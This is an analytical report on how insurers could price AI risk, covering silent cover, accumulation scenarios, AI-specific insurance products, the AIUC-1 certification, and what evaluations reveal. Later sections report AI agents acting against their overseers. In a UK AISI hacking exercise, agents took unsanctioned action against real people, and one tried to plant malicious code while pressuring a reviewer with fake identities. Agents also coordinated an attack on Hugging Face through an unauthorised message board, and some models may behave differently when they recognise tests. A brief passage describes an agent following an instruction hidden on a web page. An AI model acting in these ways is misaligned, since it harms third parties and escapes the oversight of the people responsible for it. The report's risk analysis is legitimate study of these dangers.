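Lloyd's expected small cyber losses to become more frequent and more severe for a year or two, then level off as defenders caught up. It expected only a moderate rise in catastrophes. Most criminals want to get paid without attracting intelligence agencies, so they try to confine an attack to its intended victims. A cyber catastrophe usually happens when that control fails. AI could help criminals reach more victims, but it could also help them write malware that doesn't spread beyond its targets. States may want indiscriminate damage. Lloyd's thought their cyber weapons would improve, but was unsure whether this would make a major catastrophe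 more likely.

An AI provider is a single point of failure, much like a cloud provider, because thousands of companies can lose its service at once. Lloyd's also described harms that an ordinary outage doesn't cause. An attacker inside the provider's systems could steal whatever customers send to the model, or alter the model so that its answers quietly favour the attacker. Companies that share a model can also make correlated errors without an attacker. For instance, if several insurers used the same model to decide which customers to accept, they could all make the same mistake and struggle to discover it.

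These arguments help an insurer decide which events to study, but not what to charge. Suppose its existing model gives a 2% annual chance of a cyber catastrophe that would cost the insurer $300 million, so the pure premium is $6 million. A "moderate" rise in that chance could mean 2.2% or 3%, which would make the pure premium $6.6 million or $9 million.

Parts of the analysis are also out of date. Lloyd's thought a sharp rise in catastrophe risk was very unlikely without massive improvements in AI, which it considered improbable under the industry's oversight at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which, according to Trout and colleagues, can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser on its own. Lloyd's had also set aside harm from AI systems acting autonomously because it had too little information, so an insurer relying on the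 2024 grades would have had no scenario resembling the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

### Where the 90% estimate comes from

An insurer has to know which of its policies could pay for AI losses before it can run an AI scenario. Some of this cover is "silent", meaning the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI losses. In 2024 Swiss Re compared silent AI cover with "silent cyber". In July 2026 Trout and colleagues, a coalition led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wrote that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in silent cover and unpriced.

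The coalition took this figure from an Aon fact sheet and gave no calculation. Three of the coalition's authors work for Aon. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes) and *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS) then reported the figure as the coalition's finding. The Wall Street Journal probably quoted the same Aon estimate, so the figure's appearance in several places doesn't make it better supported.

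The percentage also depends on what counts as exposure. Suppose an insurer has 100 silent policies with limits of $1 million each and five affirmative AI policies with limits of $2 million each. Customers who buy AI cover probably use agents heavily, so their expected AI loss might be $20,000 per policy, compared with $500 per silent policy.

| Measure of exposure | Silent policies | Affirmative policies | Silent share |
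|---|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Total limits | $100 million | $10 million | 91% |
| Expected AI losses | $50,000 | $100,000 | 33% |

The "over 90% silent" figure could be accurate for policy limits, which matter to an insurer worried about its solvency, but badly wrong for expected losses, which an insurer would use to set premiums.

Existing premiums account for part of this risk, so "unpriced" is also too strong. If an agent replaces a clerk who sent one order in 500 to the wrong address, the old premium already includes something for misdirected orders. It does not include a charge for any extra errors the agent makes, or for the chance that thousands of agents make the same error together.

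Measured by policy limits, most of the exposure is probably silent, because nearly every business has liability insurance and few have bought AI cover. But insurers would struggle to check the figure against their own records. Mixides (2026), in *KYND warns insurers of growing hidden AI accumulation risk*, reports KYND's warning that companies don't always tell their insurers when they adopt AI tools. KYND sells risk data to insurers, so it benefits from the worry, but its claim is consistent with the fact that most application forms used to ask little about AI.

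Underwriters seem fairly relaxed about AI risk. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members on AI loss scenarios, and nearly half of the respondents, 94% of whom were underwriters, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. They concede that underwriters may have chosen better-run customers, but doubt that this explains the whole gap.

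But the two surveys asked different questions. A bakery chain that uses AI only to write advertisements could manage it adequately without a system for governing agents. The comparison gives underwriters a reason to ask customers more questions, but it doesn't show how much underwriters have underestimated the risk.

### One model failure, from trigger to claims

CSIS argues that no insurer has yet credibly priced the accumulation risk created by foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. An invented scenario shows which inputs an insurer could obtain and which it would have to guess.

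An insurer has 10,000 business customers. One Friday evening, a leading AI developer updates its model, and the new version confuses the day with the month in some dates. Agents running on it cancel contracts they misread as expired, pay invoices months early and delete records that look out of date. Nothing crashes, and many companies don't notice until Tuesday. Trout and colleagues warn that agents often fail this way, appearing to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

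The insurer first estimates how many customers the failure would reach. Aon's *AI Risk 2026* reports that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. The coalition reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments, which suggests an average share of about 27% each. The scenario rounds this up to 30%. The coalition took the 80% figure from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic.

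| Step | Share | Customers remaining | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All business customers | | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Use AI in some part of the business | 88% | 8,800 | Published survey figure |
| Let agents change orders, records or payments | 25% | 2,200 | Assumed |
| Use the failing model | 30% | 660 | Assumed, guided by published market shares |
| Have no check that catches the error in time | 50% | 330 | Assumed |

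The insurer then has to work out which policies would pay. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI* warns that one AI event can trigger several policies at once. Every number in the table below is an assumption, and the average payments already account for retentions and limits.

| Policy | What the claim is for | Claims | Average payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Restoring records and replacing lost income | 200 | $400,000 | $80 million |
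| Errors and omissions | Clients sue over cancelled orders and missed deadlines | 60 | $1.5 million | $90 million |
| Directors and officers | Shareholders sue after share prices fall | 4 | $5 million | $20 million |
| General liability | People are hurt after agents cancel safety inspections | 5 | $2 million | $10 million |
| Crime | None, because nobody stole anything | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| **All policies** | | **269** | | **$200 million** |

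The cyber row is especially uncertain. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* points out that insurers wrote current cyber policies without fully autonomous systems in mind, so it is unclear whether an agent's own actions count as an insured event. If courts decided that a model misreading dates while still running was not a "system failure", the insurer might owe nothing under its cyber policies, and its total would fall to $120 million. But if 80% of the companies using the failing model, rather than half, had no effective check, the original total would rise to $320 million.

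Even a rough total can help the insurer limit its losses. If it capped cyber policy payments for the failure of an outside AI model at $250,000 per customer, its cyber bill would fall from $80 million to at most $50 million. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude such failures entirely for now, because they consider losses that accumulate across customers in this way uninsurable. To apply the exclusion, an insurer would have to show that the model caused the loss, rather than the way the customer had set up its agent. It would need detailed logs to do so, which many customers may not keep.

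Reinsurance could make an even bigger difference. Suppose a reinsurer has agreed to pay up to $150 million of the insurer's costs from any one event above the first $50 million. If all the claims count as one event, the insurer pays $50 million and the reinsurer pays $150 million. If each customer's loss counts as a separate event, none of them reaches $50 million, and the insurer pays the full $200 million. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers consider specifying in their policies what links separate losses into one event. In this scenario that could be the faulty update, and the reinsurance contract would need matching wording.

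The insurer still can't say what to charge, because the price depends on how often a failure like this happens. If it happens once in 20 years, it adds $10 million a year to the pure premium, or $1,000 per customer. If it happens once in 200 years, it adds $100 per customer. The insurer could ask experts to estimate the frequency. It could also run the same exercise for cloud infrastructure or agent frameworks (the software used to build and run agents), both of which PYMNTS lists as further sources of accumulation.

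The closest real precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world. Trout and colleagues estimate the US losses at tens of billions of dollars. The outage is good evidence that one supplier's mistake can stop thousands of unrelated businesses at once, but weaker evidence of what an AI failure would cost. People notice a crashed computer immediately and can start to repair it, whereas an AI agent that misreads dates may do damage unnoticed for days.

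### Dollar losses without probabilities

Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. An upstream failure could cost far more. If the insurer in the date scenario had 2% of the market and the other insurers had similar customers, the market would owe about $10 billion, at least 20 times the loss Kalinich considered manageable.

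Trout, Kalinich and colleagues also describe a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage. They suggest it could cost the United States several trillion dollars of economic output over five years if insurers withdrew cover, companies stopped adopting AI, regulators reacted harshly and investors pulled out. For comparison, they cite the 2015 power grid study and an earlier Cambridge scenario about malicious code, neither of which concerns today's AI. In their summary, they don't tie the $100 billion to a particular event, so an insurer can't work out what its own policies would pay.

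Rosanes calls the $100 billion figure a risk scenario, not a forecast, and reports that some people in the industry think the coalition's warnings are overstated, since AIUC benefits when more companies buy specialist AI cover. That interest is a reason to be especially cautious about the figures in the trillions, which depend on how frightened insurers and investors would be after the disaster.

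AIUC's separate estimate of $200 billion measures forgone economic growth, which no insurance policy would cover, so it is not a loss scenario. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years, depending partly on how well prepared the country is. The US preparedness score is 0.77. AIUC chose a lower score of 0.71 and a higher one of 0.79, then scaled the gain in proportion to each. The two results differ by about $205 billion in annual output at the end of the decade.

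| Source | Event | Loss | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's | AI-assisted cyber attacks and failures of AI providers | None | None, only a "moderate" rise in catastrophes |
| Kalinich, in AI Central | A large loss at one company | $400–500 million | None |
| Trout and colleagues | The CrowdStrike outage | Tens of billions of dollars in the US | None, but it has happened once |
| Trout and colleagues | A severe AI disaster | About $100 billion in direct damage | None |

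The dollar figures aren't directly comparable because Kalinich's is for what insurers would pay, while the two larger ones include uninsured damage. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none for larger ones, for which they look mainly to governments. An insurer can use that threshold to think about which events to cover, but it needs a return period to set a price, and none of these sources gives one.

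Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to develop formal AI catastrophe scenarios, and want the Council of Lloyd's and British and American authorities to commission or prompt them. If insurers all used the same scenario, a regulator could combine their results and find risks that no insurer could see alone. Suppose 50 insurers trace the same model failure through their policies and each reports a loss of $200 million, and 30 of them each expect to recover $150 million from the same reinsurer. Each of the 30 might look safe on its own, but the regulator could see that the reinsurer would owe $4.5 billion and ask whether it could pay.

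## How do AI-specific insurers turn audits into cover and a price?

Insurers that specialise in AI mostly cover errors that happen often enough to measure, such as a fraud detector missing a stolen card or a chatbot quoting the wrong price, rather than rare disasters. Before selling a policy, they examine or test the customer's system, and they can use the results in place of past claims.

### What each policy pays for

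Munich Re has been selling AI cover the longest, starting in 2018 with a policy for a fraud detection model. Its aiSure policies can pay when a model misses an agreed level of performance, and Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the customer doesn't have to show that anyone is legally liable. One customer, Barker, values luxury assets that borrowers offer as collateral and promises to pay lenders the shortfall if an asset sells for less than its valuation. Munich Re insures that promise. If Barker values a watch at $100,000 and the lender can sell it for only $80,000, Barker owes the lender $20,000 and claims it from Munich Re. Other named customers include Qumata, whose software assesses the health of insurance applicants, and BforeAI, which predicts cyberattacks.

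The agreed level can be very demanding. Guarantees mentioned on the podcast Data Science Conversations include 99.9% for preventing card fraud and 100% for finding faults in solar panels. Under a 100% guarantee, the seller owes compensation whenever the model misses a fault. The insurer Mosaic now sells similar cover with Munich Re, for up to €15 million. Its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the threshold separately for each risk, based on the model and what its seller has promised.

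Armilla, a Toronto company, sells liability cover as a Lloyd's coverholder, meaning that Lloyd's insurers authorise it to issue policies on their behalf. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Armilla's policy covers hallucinations (false or misleading output), models whose performance deteriorates over time, and the cost of defending the resulting lawsuits. Armilla names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex among its backers.

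Chaucer also sells the Armilla policy alongside its own cyber policy. The AI policy should pay if an AI customer service agent emails one person's records to another by mistake, and the cyber policy should pay if a hacker steals the records. It is less clear which applies if a hacker hides an instruction on a web page and the agent follows it and sends out the records. Chaucer and Armilla have agreed in advance on rules for dividing such losses, so the customer doesn't have to sue both insurers to find out which policy pays.

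Testudo covers lawsuits over generative AI, such as a photographer's claim that a company's AI-generated advertisement copied her work. AIUC arranges cover for agents that have passed its own standard, AIUC-1. AIUC's first customer to go live was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents.

| Product | What triggers payment | Reported limit | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure | A model misses an agreed performance level | €15 million for the version sold by Mosaic | Munich Re for its own policies |
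| Armilla | An AI system's errors or underperformance lead to a liability claim | $25 million | Lloyd's insurers, including Chaucer |
| Testudo | Someone sues over generative AI | $9.25 million | Lloyd's insurers, including Atrium and QBE |
| AIUC | A certified agent causes a covered loss | At most $50 million | Traditional insurers |

Armilla announced its increased limit in January 2026 (Armilla, 2026). Testudo's figure is less reliable because it comes from Agent Insured, an anonymous website. The AIUC figure is the highest limit that Trout and colleagues report for any standalone AI policy, so the ElevenLabs limit may be much lower.

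### Pricing a guarantee from an error rate

Suppose a company sells a model that estimates how much capacity is left in a used car battery. It guarantees that each estimate will be within five percentage points of the true figure and pays the buyer $1,000 for each one that isn't. Before the insurer offers cover, the company tests the model on 999 batteries whose capacity a laboratory has measured. The model's estimate is off by more than five points for 19 of them.

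Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, a paper by researchers at Munich Re and Oxford, show how to turn such a test into a cautious failure probability without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. In the simplest case, with the same tolerance for every battery and a future mix of batteries like the one in the test, their method reduces to

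estimated failure probability = (k + 1) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of tests and k the number of failures. Here it gives 20/1,000, or 2%, slightly more than the observed 1.9%. Singh and colleagues prove that, on average, the estimate is no lower than the true failure probability.

If the company sells 10,000 estimates next year, it should expect 200 failures, costing $200,000. It has little reason to insure those, because it can include $20 in the price of each estimate. It is more worried about a year with far more failures, so it buys a policy that pays $1,000 for each failure after the first 300, up to $1 million. The insurer thinks there is a one in ten chance that a new type of battery will make the model less accurate.

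| | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Failure rate | 2% | 6% |
| Failures in 10,000 estimates | 200 | 600 |
| Company pays | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Insurer pays | $0 | $300,000 |

The pure premium is 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. If the insurer aims to pay out 60% of its premiums in claims, it charges $50,000, a rate on line of 5%.

The 2% comes from the test, but the price depends almost entirely on the bad year, and the probability of that year is a guess. Singh and colleagues can adjust their estimate if the mix of batteries changes, as long as the same readings still indicate the same condition. That might not be true for a new type of battery. Munich Re's *aiSure* acknowledges a related problem, that a model repeats a mistake until someone finds and corrects it.

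The insurer can correct a bad guess quickly, though. The company sells about 830 estimates a month, so the insurer should see about 17 failures in an ordinary month and 50 in a bad one, assuming buyers check their batteries. It would notice the difference within weeks and could insist on a fix or charge more at renewal. Testing and daily use produce loss data far faster than fire or hurricane claims, and a few years of such policies would also show how often models deteriorate.

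The same formula gives a useless answer for catastrophes. If an agent completes 999 test tasks without causing one, the estimated probability is 1 in 1,000 per task, which would mean 1,000 catastrophes a year for an agent that performs a million tasks a year. To bring the estimate down to one catastrophe in 100 years, the insurer would need about 100 million tests without a catastrophe, all representative of the agent's real work.

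An outsider can't reproduce the price of a real aiSure policy, even for ordinary errors. Munich Re states that a model's quality and stability determine the premium, and its researchers have published ways to estimate error rates. But the company doesn't publish what it adds for deterioration, capital or profit. Armilla, Testudo and AIUC do not appear to have published their premium formulas either.

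### From the AIUC-1 standard to an ElevenLabs claim

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, illustrates these with an agent that can issue refunds. It lists four controls: a restriction on which payment tools the agent can use, a cap on the size or number of transactions, a log of every tool it uses and, optionally, human approval of sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent issue a refund it shouldn't.

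AIUC revises the standard quarterly. The latest revision highlighted in Mindgard's mid-year guide, *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), is January's, which clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents. ElevenLabs (2026) announced its policy on February 11.

A company usually takes one to two months to get through the process:

1. **Scope.** The company decides which agents to submit. According to the audit firm Schellman, companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
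2. **Controls.** AIUC's staff compare the company's safeguards with the standard and identify gaps, which the company then fixes.
3. **Tests.** AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000, according to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*.
4. **Audit and certificate.** An accredited auditor such as Schellman collects evidence of how the company manages its agents. AIUC issues the certificate.
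5. **Underwriting.** Insurers use the results to decide whether to offer a policy and at what price.
6. **Retesting.** The certificate lasts 12 months but, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, stays valid only if AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months.

ElevenLabs says its technology powers more than three million voice agents, which customers use for work as varied as sales and scheduling. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that testing the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment is safe, because much depends on its instructions, tools and permissions. By the same reasoning, the 5,000 tests behind the ElevenLabs policy can't establish that three million differently configured agents are safe. Quarterly retesting can also miss changes made between tests. AIUC recommends reassessment after any material change, such as a new model version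 or wider permissions, but an insurer would need to know about the change.

AIUC's policy with ElevenLabs covers financial losses from hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). Suppose a hotel chain's voice agent invents a generous cancellation rule, and the chain has to refund 400 guests $500 each, a loss of $200,000. A claims adjuster would check the logs to see whether the agent made up the rule or read it from an outdated document the hotel supplied. Trout and colleagues suggest also giving the same prompts to the underlying model without the software built around it, to see whether the error came from the model or the software.

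That test could decide whether the hotel's loss is insured. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of an outside provider's model, and that exclusion would apply to hallucinations too. A policy that combined it with hallucination cover could pay when ElevenLabs' own software caused the false answer but not when the outside model did. A buyer would have to read the wording closely to know how much of the advertised cover remained.

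### How test scores could set the price of agent cover

AIUC promised at its launch that its prices would reflect how safe each system is, Fortune (2025) reported. The nearest thing to a published method is the outline formula in Trout and colleagues' report:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin).

Probability here is the chance of a failure each time the agent is used, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and accumulation. Trout and colleagues don't give values for any of the terms.

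In an invented example, an agent handles a million calls a year and makes a costly error on one in 100,000, with an average loss of $20,000 per error. The expected annual loss is $200,000. The insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in finance and 1.2 for accumulation, then divides by 0.9 to leave a 10% profit margin. The premium is $320,000. With an accumulation factor of 3, the premium would be $800,000. The insurer can't determine the right accumulation factor by testing this one agent, because accumulation depends on what its other customers use. Trout and colleagues say this factor is the most uncertain, though they think accumulation is currently low or manageable through exclusions.

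The insurer also has to use the right kind of test for each term. Trout and colleagues use red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, to judge how bad a failure could be, and tests under normal conditions to judge how often failures happen. If testers break an agent in 50 of 5,000 attacks, it fails in 1% of attacks. The insurer can't use that rate to predict 10,000 failures in a million ordinary calls, because most callers only want to change an appointment. To use it, the insurer would also need to know how many callers attack the agent, which the test doesn't measure.

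Pricing by the agent's job is probably more useful than charging everyone a flat price. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* calculates that, under a flat price, customers using agents for document processing and web automation would subsidise those using them for financial operations by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode of work, and would then stop buying. The paper limits its method to narrow jobs, such as translation, coding or audits, where the agent's tasks and permissions are clear in advance. For agents without comparable loss histories, it recommends waiting until someone narrows the job, caps the loss or finds a public arrangement for the risk.

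Trout and colleagues cite cyber insurance as evidence that insurers who examine their customers' technology have fewer claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap in loss ratios between the best five and the worst five reached 74 percentage points in 2020. But this comparison sorts insurers by loss ratio, so luck alone would have produced a gap, and five groups is a small sample. Stronger evidence would be that customers with good test scores later had fewer claims. AI insurers could check this using small claims within a few years.

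### Would any of these policies pay after a catastrophe?

These policies could pay a small part of a catastrophic loss, but insurers haven't designed them for one. Munich Re contrasts aiSure with traditional policies that protect against catastrophes, and recommends it for "high frequency, low severity events". Armilla's policy in the Chaucer package applies only if no cyber event has occurred, so it might not cover losses caused by an agent that broke into other companies' systems. Armilla also refuses to insure AI used for medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Agent Insured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model*. If that is correct, Armilla won't cover the errors most likely to injure many people at once.

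The limits are also far too low. If a shared fault in ElevenLabs' software caused 1% of its three million agents to lose $10,000 each, the total would be $300 million. Even a $50 million limit would cover a sixth of that.

AIUC-1 addresses catastrophes only weakly. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard's society section includes requirements to "implement or document guardrails" against the use of a company's AI for cyberattacks or catastrophic misuse. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by a cybersecurity executive, warns that a company can satisfy some of these requirements with documents alone. The standard has no controls for companies that provide the underlying models, so an insurer couldn't use it to assess a frontier developer.

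### The certifier's stake in the sale

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more companies pass, and the companies choose which agents to submit. They also choose their auditor from AIUC-accredited firms, which compete for repeat business.

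AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. How much they would hurt depends on who pays the claims. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, and Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, describes AIUC's stake as commission, partly contingent on how the insurer's policies perform. Suppose AIUC earns a 15% commission on a $1 million premium, plus another 5% if claims are low. A $20 million claim would cost the insurer $20 million, but AIUC would immediately lose only its $50,000 bonus. AIUC could also lose the insurer's trust and future business, which may matter more, but the rating agencies had the same incentive.

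Outside auditors reduce the conflict somewhat. Schellman describes its evidence collection as independent, and BSI, another audit firm, makes a similar claim for the certification. Both examine how a company manages its agents, while AIUC runs the technical tests whose scores an insurer would use to set a price. The auditors therefore provide little protection against a lenient test. In their comparison of AI standards, Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them work for AIUC. They say that other co-authors checked the comparison for fairness but took no position on AIUC-1's merits.

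Munich Re also assesses the models it insures, but it pays claims from its own capital, so it loses money if it underestimates their errors. Armilla is closer to AIUC because it evaluates AI systems for policies that Lloyd's insurers back. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their auditors creates a conflict of interest, and that insurers should back the assessment with their own capital instead. Gabriel Weil of the institute is one of Trout's co-authors. The argument supports Munich Re's arrangement better than AIUC's, unless the insurers behind AIUC check its work.

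They could do so at modest cost by hiring another firm to repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests each quarter. They could also require AIUC to pay the first part of every loss, so that it would cover most of a $200,000 claim like the hotel's. Publishing the pass rate, and later the claims of companies that passed with high and low scores, would let customers judge the certificate.

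## Can evaluations and near misses predict catastrophic loss?

A test can reveal that an AI agent will try something dangerous, but an insurer needs to know how often that will lead to a claim. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running seven models through a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

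Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14.4%. Insurers can't use this rate as the loss frequency they lack, because it does not appear to apply to ordinary use. If it did, a developer whose customers gave its agents 10 million tasks a year would be responsible for about 820,000 such incidents, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

### From a test result to a premium

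To calculate an expected loss from the test result, the insurer has to estimate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, how likely the behaviour is to cause harm, how large the harm would be, and whether the developer would legally owe damages for it. The example below uses the developer's policy from earlier examples, which pays up to $300 million above a $100 million retention. The example counts only tasks that resemble the test, and assumes that any harm that triggers a payout uses the full $300 million.

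| Link in the chain | Value | Result so far | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks a year | 10 million | 10 million tasks | Assumed, but the developer would know |
| Share that resembles the test | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 tasks | Assumed |
| Rate of unsanctioned action in the test | 8.2% | 820 incidents a year | Measured |
| Reduction from safeguards and clearer instructions | 100-fold | 8.2 incidents a year | Assumed |
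| Chance that an incident does at least $400 million of harm | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0082 a year | Assumed |
| Chance that the developer has to pay for it | 50% | 0.0041 a year | Assumed |
| Payment under the policy | $300 million | $1.23 million a year | Policy terms |

The pure premium is about $1.2 million. It would be about $0.7 million or $2.2 million at the ends of the 95% interval around 8.2%. But it would be $12 million if the safeguards reduced the rate only tenfold, and $120,000 if they reduced it a thousandfold. More runs of the same kind would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how much the safeguards help.

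Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, describes a similar chain in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*. An underwriter would need a measurement of the AI system that correlates with how often losses happen, a way to get from that to the size of the losses, and a way to add up losses across a portfolio. Proeve hasn't seen anyone demonstrate this in public. For now, an insurer has to fill the gaps with expert estimates.

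### What AISI's 8.2% measured

The 8.2% is an average over models that behaved very differently.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

If AISI had run Mythos 5 more often and the others less, the average would have been higher. An insurer covering one developer should therefore start from that developer's own row, even though fewer runs make the interval wider.

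These intervals also assume that the runs were independent, which is doubtful because one agent left behind accounts and materials that later agents found and used. AISI also traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it catalogued to a single sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs contained only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval for all models would widen to about 3.6–17.8%.

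The conditions of the test were also far from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents behaved the same way in runs where they had everything they needed.

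Most of these conditions probably raised the rate, though nobody has measured by how much. A tester could repeat the exercise in a sealed copy of the internet with the filters on and clear instructions. The tester would need about 3,650 runs without an incident, 30 times as many as AISI carried out, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen a hundredfold, to 0.082%. That is a lot of computing for one exercise, but much less than the 100 million clean tests an insurer would need to rule out catastrophes directly.

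A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets were real, and describes the evidence as mixed. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks but recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in them. The tester would measure 1%, and the insurer would charge half of what it should. If the agent instead takes more risks when it believes its targets are fictional, the measured rate would be too high. The insurer could check by comparing test results with logs of the same model at work, which only the developer or its customers can provide.

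### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

Most published evaluations are less useful to an insurer than AISI's exercise. In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re argued that current evaluation methods were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for it. The broker's Ed Pocock said that benchmarks measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers want to know how models fail, how often, and whether many would fail together (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

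Many benchmarks have also become too easy. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) gives two of the broker's examples: Gemini 3.1 Pro scores about 95% on a test of scientific reasoning, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scores about 98% on HumanEval, a programming test. HumanEval has 164 problems, so another model that scored 99% would have solved one or two more. An insurer can't justify charging two customers different prices because of so small a difference. Developers also train models on material from the benchmarks, which raises scores without making the models more reliable.

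For catastrophe cover, the most serious gap in evaluations is correlated failure. Rosanes cites an outage at a large technology provider in November 2025 that cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion. A score for any one customer's system doesn't measure the risk of a loss like that. Gallagher Re adds that developers who train for the same benchmarks may end up with models that behave alike, in which case insuring companies that use different models would spread the risk less than it seems to.

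The broker wants evaluations with real-world inputs and deliberate attacks, repeated as developers update their models. Global Reinsurance says they should measure hallucination rates, the consistency of a model's decisions, how it fails and the potential for correlated failure. The cost needn't be an obstacle. Gallagher Re reports that one broad set of benchmarks run on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Behavioural tests costing ten times as much would come to about 4% of the $1.2 million pure premium in the example above.

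Access is harder to get. Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Rosanes quotes Pocock as saying, "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." The warning is fair, though Pocock's firm earns money when reinsurers sell more cover. But AISI did test Mythos, so insurers could still learn from an independent tester if it published enough detail. A model with few users also performs fewer tasks, which reduces the exposure even if the failure rate is unknown.

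An insurer could also test a public model of similar ability. According to Risk & Insurance, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same hacking tests. Such a test would be a reasonable way to estimate what criminals could do with the model, but a poor way to estimate how often its own agents go beyond their instructions, because Mythos 5 did so about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's exercise.

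### The 2026 incidents as near misses

A near miss is an event that would have ended in disaster if something else had also gone wrong. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so insurers could learn from them sooner. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 caused Hugging Face a loss and was also a near miss for a larger one. Anthropic has reported incidents involving its own models, and AISI's exercise produced another.

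The Hugging Face attack is the best documented. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that agents had coordinated the attack over several days through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200, each in a supposedly separate test environment.

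For an insurer, the coordination is more worrying than the break-in. Hundreds of agents would almost never fail together if their failures were independent, but agents that exchange messages can share one agent's discovery with all the others. An agent in AISI's exercise also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents. Risk can therefore accumulate among one customer's agents while they are running, as well as across customers that share a model.

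The insurer still can't estimate a frequency by counting these incidents. Several became public within a few weeks, but they all came from hacking tests, and organisations may have found more because they had started looking. AISI is now searching its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and any incidents it finds will raise the count without any change in the hazard. Counting also gives a harmless breach of the rules the same weight as a narrowly avoided disaster, so the insurer needs to estimate how close each incident came to disaster.

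### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for reactors for decades. An expert committee recommended the idea in 1978, and the NRC set up a programme after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Its analysts look for precursors, events that could have led to core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the steps:

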